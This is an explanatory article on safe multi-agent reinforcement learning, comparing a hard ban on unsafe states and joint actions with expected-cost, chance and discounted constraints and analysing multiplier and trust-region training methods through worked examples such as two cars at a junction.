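# Maximising Team-Average Return in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Without Ever Visiting Unsafe States or Actions

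## What is the team asked to maximise, and what must never happen?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or cars on a road, learn in a shared environment, and what happens to each depends on what all of them do.

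Under the strictest safety requirement, the system's designers list the situations and combinations of actions that must never occur. The agents must then earn as many points as they can, on average across the team, without any of these ever occurring. The ban applies during learning as well as in the finished system. This is difficult because agents that learn by trial and error must avoid the banned situations and actions without ever trying them.

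### One agent

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For a car, this might be its position and speed and those of nearby cars. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a) is the score for taking that action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

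The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards from now on. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. It has to use its own experience either to estimate them or to learn directly which actions lead to high returns. It therefore has to explore, because it has no data on what an action does in a given state until it tries that action there.

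### Several agents

With N agents, the model becomes a Markov game in which all agents share a state s. At each step, every agent i picks an action a_i, and these form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N). The state and joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward r_i(s, a), so one agent's reward can depend on what another does.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses test grid worlds in which each agent can stay in place or move in one of four directions. Two such agents have 25 joint actions, and ten would have almost ten million. The agents also learn at the same time, so an action that once brought an agent a high reward may bring a low one after another agent changes its policy.

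A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in each state. If a central controller observes everything and chooses every agent's action, the team is in effect one agent with a very large set of actions, and single-agent methods apply. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, point out that in sensor networks or transport systems such a controller may not exist or may cost too much, and that routing all communication through one point makes the system harder to enlarge and easier to attack. They instead have each agent choose its own action given the state, independently of the others. The joint policy π(a | s) is then the product of the agents' own probabilities π_i(a_i | s), and is called a product policy.

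A common compromise is to train the agents centrally but run them separately. The training program may use every agent's data, but after training each agent acts on its own policy without a central controller. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023) chose this approach in *DeCOM* because central control scales poorly to large teams, and they tested their method on a simulated fleet of 500 ride-hailing vehicles.

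Other teams have no central controller, even during training. In the 2018 work of Zhang and colleagues, the agents communicate over a network whose links may change over time. Every agent sees the state and the joint action, but only its own reward. Each agent estimates how good joint actions are for the whole team, updates that estimate using its own reward, and then combines it with its neighbours' estimates. Repeating this spreads information about rewards across the network, although no agent sends its rewards to another.

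Current work also restricts what each agent may observe. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each agent acts on its own local state and learns from agents at most k links away. This works if distant agents have little influence, meaning that changes outside the neighbourhood shift an agent's estimated value by at most c·ρ^(k+1), with ρ below 1. Each extra link therefore multiplies the maximum error by ρ.

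### The averaged score

The team's goal is to find the joint policy with the largest team-average return:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · (1/N) Σ_i r_i(s_t, a_t) ]

The team is asked to maximise the expected sum, over all steps t from 0 onwards, of γ^t times the average reward of its N agents at step t. The expectation E is over the starting state, the agents' random choices of action and the environment's response. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) studies fully cooperative games, in which all agents have the same reward function, so the average is just that shared reward. The averaged form is more general because it allows agents to have different tasks.

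Maximising the average return gives the same best policy as maximising the sum, because dividing by N doesn't change how policies rank. A change that lowers one agent's return by three points and raises another's by four therefore counts as an improvement. J sets no minimum return for each agent, so the best policy may leave an agent with zero.

The discounted objective J(π) is easy to confuse with the long-run average reward per step, the limit of (1/T) · E[ Σ_t (1/N) Σ_i r_i ] over the first T steps as T grows without bound. Zhang and colleagues maximised this undiscounted average in 2018, and the 2026 work on networked agents still uses an objective of this kind. The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns a team-average reward of 5 per step for the first ten steps and 1 per step after that, while a steady policy always earns 2. At γ = 0.9, the first policy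 has a discounted total of about 36, against 20 for the steady one. But its long-run average is only 1, against 2, because the first ten steps don't affect the average over an infinite run. When γ is above roughly 0.972, the discounted total is also higher for the steady policy. For tasks without an end, *Reward Centering* (2024) treats the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm, but in J(π) it is part of the problem, so changing γ can change which policy is best.

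Penalising unsafe states and actions in the team's score is a poor way to ban them, whether the score is a long-run average or a discounted sum. A long-run average gives zero weight to any finite period, including the whole learning period, so a team that crashes in its first hour and then recovers fully scores the same as one that never crashed. A discounted sum gives little weight to late crashes. At γ = 0.9, a million-point penalty for a crash at step 100 lowers the sum by only about 27 points.

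ElSayed-Aly and colleagues put two agents on each of four grid maps and gradually raised the penalty for a collision. With independent Q-learning, where each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the others, no penalty guaranteed evaluation runs without collisions. Higher penalties also made the agents slower to reach their targets, and on two maps the agents gave up on the targets altogether. The agents still explored at a rate of 5% during evaluation, so some collisions may have come from random moves rather than bad policies. But agents also make random moves while they learn, and a penalty does nothing to stop those moves. It can teach an agent that an action is bad only through experience.

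### The ban

So the ban has to stand outside the score, as a constraint. Let U be the unsafe set, the pairs of state and joint action that must never occur. To forbid a state outright, put it into U together with every joint action. Let π_0, π_1, …, π_K be the joint policies that the team executes while it learns, and let π* be the one it finally keeps. The hard constraint is that, for every one of these policies,

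P_π( (s_t, a_t) ∈ U for some t ≥ 0 ) = 0.

If the policy changes during a run, the constraint applies to the whole run. Within these limits, the team looks for the policy π* with the highest J. The constraint has no discount factor γ, so an unsafe step counts the same whenever it occurs. It also has no 1/N factor, so safe behaviour by other agents cannot offset one agent's unsafe step.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write nearly the same condition for a single agent: the probability of ever reaching a state with positive cost must be zero. They argue that where failure is catastrophic, no number of failures is acceptable, so a positive limit is meaningless. However, they apply the condition only to the finished policy and leave safe exploration aside, assuming that training takes place in a simulator or a controlled setting where violations do no harm. If such a setting exists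 and resembles the real one closely enough, this approach is sensible and makes the problem much easier. It fails for a team that has to learn on real roads or with real robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues address that case by requiring that no unsafe state be visited during learning, since robots and cars may break while they explore. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise rejects a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly.

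U contains joint actions, not just the actions of single agents, because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give an example with two agents next to each other in a row of six cells. The left agent can safely stay put if the right one stays too, but not if the right one moves left. Gu and colleagues use the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. However, their formal model cannot directly express this danger, because each agent's cost depends only on the state and that agent's own action. The model can register a crash only afterwards, through the state that follows. Defining U on joint actions forbids the combination of actions that causes the crash.

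### Where the two halves come from

The team-average objective and the ban on unsafe states and actions come from separate papers. The 2018 work on networked agents supplied the averaged objective but had no safety constraints. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the network and the private rewards but switches to the discounted sum, which gives J(π) as written above. (It equivalently minimises the negative of the return.) It also gives every agent safety constraints that depend on everyone's actions, and its training algorithm penalises violations. But these are expected-cost constraints, which limit expected long-term totals and allow single runs to exceed the limit.

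Later work on cooperative teams has mostly taken the same approach. Yang and colleagues, who trace the team-average reward back to the 2018 paper among others, cap the team's average expected cost. In October 2026, *SafeDiSTL* still set a cost budget for each episode (one run of the task). Kushwaha and colleagues find that constraining expected cumulative cost is the popular choice across the field. They describe constraints that must hold at every step as significantly harder, and note that many algorithms enforce those through an outside mechanism.

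ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ban unsafe behaviour and enforce the ban with a shield, a component that checks proposed actions and replaces the dangerous ones. But each of their agents pursues its own return. The full problem combines their ban with the team-average objective from the other line of work. However, the 2018 convergence proofs assume that every agent gives every action a positive probability in every state, which keeps the team exploring. Under a hard constraint, that assumption can lead agents to take forbidden actions, as a very small example shows.

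### Two cars at a junction

Two cars repeatedly meet at a junction. There is only one state, and at each step each car either goes or waits. Going earns car 1 four points and car 2 two points, while waiting earns nothing. If both go, they collide, so that joint action is in U. The cars still earn their points when they collide, which keeps the rewards simple and leaves safety entirely to the constraint.

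| Car 1 | Car 2 | Reward of car 1 | Reward of car 2 | Team average | In U? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | goes | 4 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| goes | waits | 4 | 0 | 2 | no |
| waits | goes | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| waits | waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Without a safety constraint, the team maximises its return by sending both cars at every step, which is unsafe. It collects 3 per step, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 at γ = 0.9. The best safe policy sends car 1 every time, for 2 per step and a total of 20, which is a third less. Car 2 earns nothing under this policy because it never gets to go. Taking turns, with car 1 first, would be fairer and just as safe, but J would be lower, at (2 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.3.

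When the cars decide independently, car 1 goes with probability p and car 2 with probability q. The expected team average per step is (4p + 2q)/2 = 2p + q, and the chance of a collision is pq. If both cars keep a 1% chance of going so that they continue to explore, they collide once every 10,000 steps on average. The chance of at least one collision within 10,000 steps is about 63%, and in an endless run a collision is certain. The hard constraint requires pq = 0, so at least one car must have a probability of exactly zero.

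This also makes the best policy harder to reach. Suppose the team starts with car 2 always going and car 1 always waiting, which earns 1 per step. To reach the safe optimum of 2, car 2 has to stop and car 1 has to go. If car 1 starts going first, even occasionally, the cars can collide. If car 2 stops first, the team's score falls to 0 before it can rise, so an algorithm that accepts only improvements will keep the starting policy.

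Zhang and colleagues built a similar trap in 2026 without a safety constraint. Two agents choose between actions a and b, and the team earns 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing if they differ. When each agent's probability of picking a is below one third, gradient ascent, which makes small changes in whatever direction raises the score, pushes both agents towards b and the lower reward. That trap comes from the rewards, whereas the one at the junction comes from the ban, which separates the good policies from one another. The junction's rewards alone would not trap the cars, since 2p + q rises with each car's probability of going. A central controller could avoid the trap by sending car 1 alone with probability m and car 2 alone otherwise. This earns an expected 1 + m per step, and the controller could raise m from 0 to 1 without ever sending both cars.

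## How does "never" differ from keeping average harm below a limit?

Most methods for safe teams limit the team's expected cost. A cost function c_i(s, a) gives agent i a number for each pair of state and joint action, often 1 if something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues then look for the joint policy with the highest team-average return that satisfies

E[ Σ_t γ^t · (1/N) Σ_i c_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

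for a limit d. The left side is the formula for the team-average return with costs in place of rewards. Its expectation averages over chance, so safe runs offset unsafe ones. Its discounted sum gives late harm less weight than early harm. Its factor 1/N averages over agents, so careful agents offset a reckless one. The hard constraint contains none of these averages.

Expected costs are popular because they have the same form as returns. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an algorithm can add a weighted cost to the reward and treat the result as an ordinary reward. An average is also the right measure for some costs. Hassan, Wadith and colleagues (2023), in *DePAint*, describe delivery drones that need to keep their energy use sustainable on average but must obey strict speed and altitude limits when they land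 at a busy hospital. Their problem therefore combines a team-average return with constraints on long-term totals and on every step.

### Chance and time

Suppose a crash costs the team 1 and ends the run. A run then costs nothing if it has no crash, and γ^t if it has one at step t. Let p_t be the probability of a crash at step t, so that the constraint becomes Σ_t γ^t p_t ≤ d. For every step up to T, the weight γ^t is at least γ^T. Therefore

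P(crash by step T) = Σ_{t≤T} p_t ≤ (1/γ^T) · Σ_{t≤T} γ^t p_t ≤ d/γ^T.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes the same step in a proof about single robots. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the chance of a crash by step 100 is at most about 27%. For step 500 the formula gives about 1,500%, so the constraint doesn't guarantee any limit on the chance of a crash in a run of that length.

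A policy can do as badly as the bound allows. A team that stays safe through step 229 and then crashes at step 230 in every run has an expected discounted cost of 0.99^230, or about 0.099, which satisfies the limit of 0.1.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) interprets such a limit by equating a discounted total with an undiscounted total over a hypothetical run of random length. At γ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. A limit of 0.1 then allows a 10% chance of crashing before the run stops. This may be reasonable for a task that lasts about 100 steps, but not for a warehouse that operates for years.

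To keep the chance of a crash by step T at or below δ, designers can set d = δ·γ^T. For a 1% chance by step 500, d has to be about 0.000066, and every further 229 steps make it ten times smaller. Paternain and colleagues prove that a discounted constraint can give such a guarantee up to any chosen step, provided that a safe enough policy exists. Their guarantee does not extend to all time, because no positive d works for every T.

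Removing the discount solves the problem with late crashes. The expected number of violations is never smaller than the chance of at least one, so an undiscounted limit of 0.01 keeps that chance at or below 1% for the whole run. *SafeDiSTL* uses an undiscounted total that rises only when a violation becomes more severe than any earlier one in the same episode, so the final total equals the severity of the worst violation, whenever that occurs. But the constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a limit of 0.1 permits a violation of severity 0.1 in every episode, or one of severity 1 in every tenth episode.

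A team that maximises its return also has a reason to use up whatever the limit allows. For the two cars at the junction, with γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 per collision and runs that continue after collisions, the best safe policy always sends car 1 alone and has a return of 20. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.1, the best policy also sends car 2 in 1% of the steps, which brings the expected cost to the limit (0.01 × 10 = 0.1). This raises the return by 0.5%, to 20.1, but creates a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 steps.

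### Agents

Suppose a team of 100 robots uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and each robot receives a cost of 1 at every step when it is unsafe. A robot that is unsafe at every step has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the other 99 robots are always safe, the team-average discounted cost is only 1.

Some researchers do not average costs over the team. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* sets a separate limit for each agent. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, compare separate limits with a cost for the whole team. Three patterns of behaviour by the 100 robots show why the choice matters. In the last column, the team receives a cost of 1 for every step in which at least one robot is unsafe.

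| Behaviour | Team-average cost | Highest cost of any robot | Cost for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same robot is unsafe at every step | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| At every step, one robot drawn at random is unsafe | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| All robots are unsafe together in 1% of steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All of this behaviour satisfies a team-average limit of 1. A separate limit of 1 for each robot stops any robot from being unsafe all the time, but still allows the random draw, in which some robot is unsafe at every step. A limit of 1 on the cost for the whole team rules out both. But this cost is the same whether one robot is unsafe or all of them are, so designers who care about the number of unsafe robots have to count them separately.

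In general, limiting the team's total cost to d also keeps each robot's cost, and hence the team average, at or below d. Limiting only the average to d is much weaker, because in a team of N robots, both the total cost and a single robot's cost can then be as high as N·d. To keep the cost of each of 100 robots at or below d by limiting only the average, the designers would have to set the limit at d/100.

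Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperative team concerns the whole team, because a collision between two agents can make everyone fail. Their team cost depends on the joint action, so it can reflect the collision itself. However, a team cost doesn't identify which agent's action caused the harm. *SafeDiSTL* gives the example of three robots carrying a payload towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward, but if all three receive equal blame, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. This ambiguity makes learning harder but doesn't weaken the constraint.

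### A limit of zero

All these differences vanish if no cost is negative and the limit is zero. Suppose every c_i(s, a) is at least 0, γ is above 0, and the expected discounted team-average cost is 0. This cost is a sum over steps and agents of the terms

γ^t · (1/N) · E[ c_i(s_t, a_t) ].

None of the terms is negative, so the sum can be zero only if each term is zero. The factors γ^t and 1/N are positive, so E[c_i(s_t, a_t)] must be zero for every agent i and every step t. Since costs are never negative, any chance of a positive cost would make its average positive, so each cost must be zero with probability one. The probability that any agent ever has a positive cost is at most the sum of the probabilities for each agent and step, which are all zero, so it is also zero.

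The policy therefore satisfies the hard constraint for the unsafe set U of all pairs (s, a) where at least one agent's cost is positive. Conversely, a policy that satisfies this constraint never incurs a cost, so its expected cost is zero. The same argument works whether each agent has its own cost or the whole team has one. At a limit of zero, all three definitions accept exactly the same policies, as long as their costs are positive on the same pairs.

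A limit of zero bans unsafe steps only if no cost is negative. Mestres and colleagues use a constraint with a limit of zero, but give safe steps a slightly negative cost. Over the T + 1 steps from 0 to T, each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1) and each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1). The negative costs offset the positive ones, so without discounting, the constraint allows up to δ unsafe steps per run on average.

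A limit of zero also leaves no slack. Paternain and colleagues prove that learners can handle their constraints with multipliers without any loss of return, but the proof assumes that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. No policy can do this when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero. There may also be no policy that meets the limit at all. Yang and colleagues allow for this because the people who set the limits may not be experts, and when no policy meets the limit, they aim to keep the violation as small as possible. That aim is sensible for a limit on operating costs, but if the constraint is a ban on crashes and no policy can meet it, the team should not start.

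Even at a cost limit of zero, the objective still averages the rewards. No safety constraint prevents car 2 from waiting for ever at the junction, because waiting is safe. The designers could require that car 2 earn an expected return of at least 5. If a central controller sends car 1 with probability m and car 2 otherwise, car 2's expected return is 20(1 − m), so m can be at most 0.75. The team-average return is 10(1 + m), so the requirement lowers its maximum from 20 to 17.5.

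Yang and colleagues treat unfairness as a cost with its own limit. In their ride-hailing simulation, a driver's unfairness cost is the squared difference between that driver's accumulated income and the average. An expected-cost constraint suits this because unfairness is a matter of degree. But again, the team can meet a limit on its average cost while one driver earns very little.

### Which constraint implies which?

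Several constraints fall between a limit on expected cost and a complete ban. Let c_t be 1 if the state and joint action at step t are in U, and 0 otherwise. The limits d and δ are above zero.

| Constraint | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The average of Σ_t γ^t c_t is at most d | Violations in some runs, or late ones in all runs |
| Total with probability one | Σ_t γ^t c_t is at most d in every run | A late violation in every run |
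| Chance at each step | At every step, P(c_t = 1) is at most δ | A violation in almost every long run |
| Chance over the run | The probability of any violation is at most δ | Violations in a share δ of runs |
| Peak with probability one | c_t = 0 at every step of every run | No violations |
| At every state | The policy never picks a banned joint action in any state | No violations, wherever the run starts |

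The peak constraint is the hard constraint, and it implies every constraint above it in the table. A limit on the total in every run implies the same limit on the average total. If the chance of a violation over the whole run is at most δ, so is the chance at each step. The reverse is false, since at the junction a 1% chance per step grew to 63% over 100 steps. Paternain and colleagues therefore define safety over whole runs.

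If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run, without discounting, is at most δ, then the chance of any violation during the run is also at most δ. Wachi and colleagues therefore call the limit on the expected total a conservative approximation of the chance constraint: every policy that meets the limit satisfies the chance constraint, but some policies that satisfy the chance constraint may exceed the limit. For example, if 1% of runs enter a banned area and stay there for 1,000 steps, the chance of a violation is 1% but the expected total is 10.

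A constraint that holds with probability one can still allow unsafe events, depending on what it limits. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A limit on average energy use would allow some trips to end with a flat battery if other trips used little energy, whereas a limit on every trip would not. A limit on every trip works well for a battery, which the car may use up gradually, but a limit of one or more collisions per run would permit a collision in every run.

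Discounting weakens even a budget that holds in every run. Wachi and colleagues show that the team can treat the budget as a changing limit on each step. The limit starts at d, and after each step it becomes the unused part divided by γ. If d = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and nothing has gone wrong, the limit exceeds 1 at step 230, so the team that always crashes at that step satisfies this constraint too. But if the limit starts at zero, it stays at zero, because zero divided by γ is zero, so the team can never visit an unsafe state or take an unsafe action.

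Reviews of the field list further constraints that allow rare harm. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a limit on the mean cost per step. One violation with a cost of 1 in a million steps raises that mean by only a millionth. Kushwaha and colleagues include conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. If 0.1% of runs have a cost of 1 and the rest have none, the average over the worst 5% is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. This measure gives bad runs much more weight than an ordinary average does, but a positive limit on it still allows some of them.

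The constraint at every state is stricter than the peak constraint because it also covers states that the team never reaches. If U bans a whole state, no policy can satisfy the stricter constraint, because every joint action in that state is forbidden. The peak constraint only requires that the team never reach such a state.

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) choose the peak constraint for a cooperative team and argue that an expected-cost constraint enforces safety only statistically. They describe their method as safe in both training and deployment, but report success and safety rates of 95% or more in simulation. A safety rate of 95% would satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but not the peak constraint.

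### During learning and afterwards

A constraint may apply to the policy that the team finally keeps, to every policy it tries, or to every step it takes. Wachi and colleagues record whether each method in their survey guarantees safety during training or only after training has converged. Of the many methods they list that limit expected total cost and learn by acting in the environment, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training. By contrast, seven of the eight methods they list for a fixed limit at every step, with probability one, have such a guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also requires its constraints to hold with probability one during training.

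If only the final policy has to be safe, the two cars may collide thousands of times before they learn that car 2 should wait. These collisions do no harm in a simulator. A team that learns from a fixed set of recorded data avoids them because it takes no actions during training, although someone had to collect the data safely.

A guarantee for every policy tried is much stronger, but its value depends on the constraint each policy must satisfy. Suppose the constraint lets each policy violate the ban in up to 0.1% of its runs. If every policy reaches that limit, the team can expect ten violations in 10,000 training runs, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

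Mestres and colleagues give this kind of guarantee for a single robot. Their method runs the current policy many times, estimates its average harm, and picks a change that improves performance while keeping the estimate within the limit. If the robot starts with a safe policy, then with high probability the average harm of every later policy stays within the limit plus a margin. The margin depends on sampling error and any bias in the estimates, and designers can allow for it by tightening the limit.

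Small margins require a lot of data. Suppose the estimates lie between −1 and 1, and the designers want to keep the sampling error in the cost at or below 0.01 through 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall. The formula requires at least 226,000 runs per update. If the constraint permits violations in 1% of runs, a policy at the limit will violate safety in about 2,260 of them. Mestres and colleagues used fewer runs than their theory requires, and found that their policies were safer than the guarantee suggested. They trained in simulation before transferring the policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone, so the violations during training did no damage.

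Even if every policy the team tries satisfies the hard constraint, that doesn't guarantee safety at every step, because switching between policies can be unsafe. At the junction, sending only car 2 and sending only car 1 are both safe, but if the team switches from the first policy to the second and car 1 changes before car 2 does, the cars collide. A central controller could switch both cars at the same step, which would be enough at the junction because it has only one state. But on a real road, a car may already be moving too fast to stop in time under a new policy that would have been safe from a standstill.

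## Do training methods that limit expected cost keep the team safe?

Most training methods that limit expected cost put a price on harm. They multiply the team's cost by a number λ, called a multiplier, subtract the result from the reward, and train the team on what is left. If J(π) is the team-average return, C(π) the expected cost and d its limit, the team maximises

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d).

After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

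λ ← max(0, λ + β · (C(π) − d)),

where β is a small step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls, at most to zero, while the cost is below it.

Gu and colleagues explain why this should lead to the right policy. If a policy exceeds the limit, a high enough λ makes its score as low as desired. If a policy meets the limit, no λ can push its score below its ordinary return. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest ordinary return among those that meet the limit. But this argument covers only the policy at the end of training, and the team also has to act earlier, while λ is still too low.

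### Rare harm needs a high price

Suppose an action earns g extra points but causes harm with probability p, and each harm has a cost of 1. If λ is the penalty per unit of cost, the action's expected net gain is g − λp, which stays positive until λ reaches g/p. For a gain of 2 points and a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, λ must exceed 2,000 to make the action unattractive.

The learner also has to discover p. If p is one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the learner tries the action 1,000 times without harm. Its estimate of the cost is then zero, so no λ, however high, will penalise the action. About 3,000 harmless tries would show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a thousand, but no number of tries can show that p is zero. A neural network may learn from harm in similar situations, but only after that harm has happened.

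For the two cars at the junction, the penalised reward is 3 − λ if both go and 2 if only car 1 goes, so both go until λ exceeds 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, d = 0.1 and β = 0.03, λ starts at zero, and the team finds the best policy for the current λ in each round. While both cars go at every step, the discounted cost is 10, so λ rises by 0.297 per round. The cars collide at every step of the first four rounds, after which λ reaches 1.188 and car 2 waits.

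Now the cost is zero, which is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.003 per round. After 63 safe rounds, λ drops below 1 and the cars collide for another round. From then on, one round in every hundred consists entirely of collisions. The average cost over each hundred rounds is exactly 0.1, so the team meets its limit on average by alternating between a safe policy and one that always crashes.

With a limit of zero, λ would never fall and the collisions would end after the fourth round, but the team would already have broken the ban during those four rounds.

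### A limit with no slack

Convergence proofs for multiplier methods usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep every cost below its limit by a margin δ > 0. This margin also limits how high the price has to go. Let λ* be the multiplier that makes the best penalised score as low as possible, and let D be that score. A policy with return J̃ and margin δ scores at least J̃ + λ*δ. It can't score more than D, so

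λ* ≤ (D − J̃)/δ.

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) uses a bound of this kind to set the maximum λ in its algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, this maximum is 2/(δ(1 − γ)), plus a term that is zero in simpler problems. When that term is zero and γ = 0.9, the maximum is 200 for a margin δ of 0.1 and 20,000 for a margin of 0.001. The number of training rounds in the paper's theorem grows with the square of the maximum, so the smaller margin requires 10,000 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

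With non-negative costs and a limit of zero, δ is zero and the bound no longer applies, but a finite λ may still be enough. If there are finitely many states and actions and a central controller chooses for everyone, the constrained problem is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear. A linear program that has a solution also has finite multipliers. At the junction, for example, any λ above 1 works. In general, though, the λ needed depends on ratios such as g/p, which the designers don't know in advance.

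With continuous actions, there may be no finite penalty λ that prevents every unsafe outcome. Suppose a car that exceeds a safe speed by x gains x points and crashes with probability x². The ratio of gain to crash probability, g/p, is then 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. For any λ of at least 1, the car's best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which gives a crash probability of 1/(4λ²). This probability falls as λ rises but never reaches zero. At λ = 100, the car still crashes once in 40,000 attempts on average.

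Strict limits also cause problems in experiments. Aydeniz and colleagues tested three methods on a team of six simulated rovers with a cost limit of 2. One was a version of their baseline that also rewarded random behaviour. Its multipliers kept growing because the agents could not meet the limit, and it earned the lowest reward of the three.

Yang and colleagues set the cost limit to zero in a game where agents collect treasure. The cost measured unfairness as the largest difference between the distances that agents had travelled. None of the eight methods they compared met the limit. The multiplier method had a cost of 8.99, about the same as the 8.91 of agents without any constraint, but its reward was −1.41, compared with 4.46 for the unconstrained agents.

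### Private rewards and costs

Lu and colleagues use multipliers in a team without a central controller, where each agent knows only its own rewards, costs and limits. In their algorithm, Safe Dec-PG, every agent keeps a copy of the parameters of the whole team's policy, along with multipliers for its own constraints. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent averages its copy of the parameters with those of its neighbours. It then changes the result in the direction that, by its current estimate, improves the team's penalised score.
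2. The team runs its policy several times. From its own rewards and costs, each agent estimates how the parameters affect its own penalised score.
3. Each agent averages its estimate of the team's best direction with its neighbours' estimates, and adds the latest change in its own. This spreads information through the network, as in the 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues.
4. Each agent checks its own constraints and adjusts its multipliers. The algorithm also shrinks the multipliers slightly, by a proportion that fades over time, because the convergence proof relies on this.

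Gu and colleagues object that forcing neighbours to agree amounts to sharing parameters, which may lead to worse policies. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) likewise criticises a networked method of this type for assuming that all agents are alike. However, in Lu and colleagues' formulation the agents agree on one long list of parameters with a separate part for each agent, so two agents can agree on the list and still behave differently.

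The more serious limitation is that the algorithm can settle on a policy far from the best one. Lu and colleagues prove that it approaches a first-order stationary point, where the agents' copies agree and no small change in the parameters or multipliers would help. At the junction, when the limit is zero and λ = 3, the algorithm can get stuck at the policy in which only car 2 goes. If car 1 goes more often, each attempt adds 2 points but causes a collision, which carries a penalty of 3. As long as there are no collisions, λ doesn't change either.

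The proof also assumes Slater's condition and a known maximum for the multipliers, so it doesn't cover a limit of zero.

Lu and colleagues tested Safe Dec-PG with five agents that each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. A safety score rose with the distance between agents, and the constraint set a minimum for its total. The team achieved much higher safety scores than one trained without constraints, and earned similar rewards. But the results are curves of average scores, so the number of collisions can't be read from them. The agents also estimated their gradients from runs of only 20 steps, so the updates ignored any later harm. At γ = 0.99, about four fifths of the weight in an infinite discounted sum comes after step 20.

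### Small steps, one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues' main algorithm, MACPO, tries to keep every policy within the limits during training by restricting each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. The distance between two policies is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at the state where it is largest.

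Their proof rests on an upper bound for each agent's expected cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν · (sum of all agents' KL divergences).

The predicted change assumes that the team will visit the same states as before, and the last term allows for the error this introduces. Its factor is ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the most a single action can change the agent's expected future cost.

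The agents update in turn, in a random order. Each agent looks for the policy that most improves the team's return, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. It considers only policies for which the bound shows that its own costs will stay within their limits. It also restricts how much its policy changes, so that the other agents' costs stay within theirs. Gu and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets all the limits, every later policy does too, and the return never falls.

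This guarantee is much stronger than the one multipliers provide because it covers training, but it still applies only to expected costs. The permitted steps are also tiny. At γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If the team is 1 below its cost limit and the predicted change is zero, the KL divergences can total at most about 0.000025.

When every cost limit is zero, the guarantee still holds, but only because the team stops learning. The algorithm calculates the permitted policy change by dividing the unused part of the other agents' limits by ν. If the current policy is safe, nothing is unused, so the permitted change is zero as long as some action somewhere could increase the cost.

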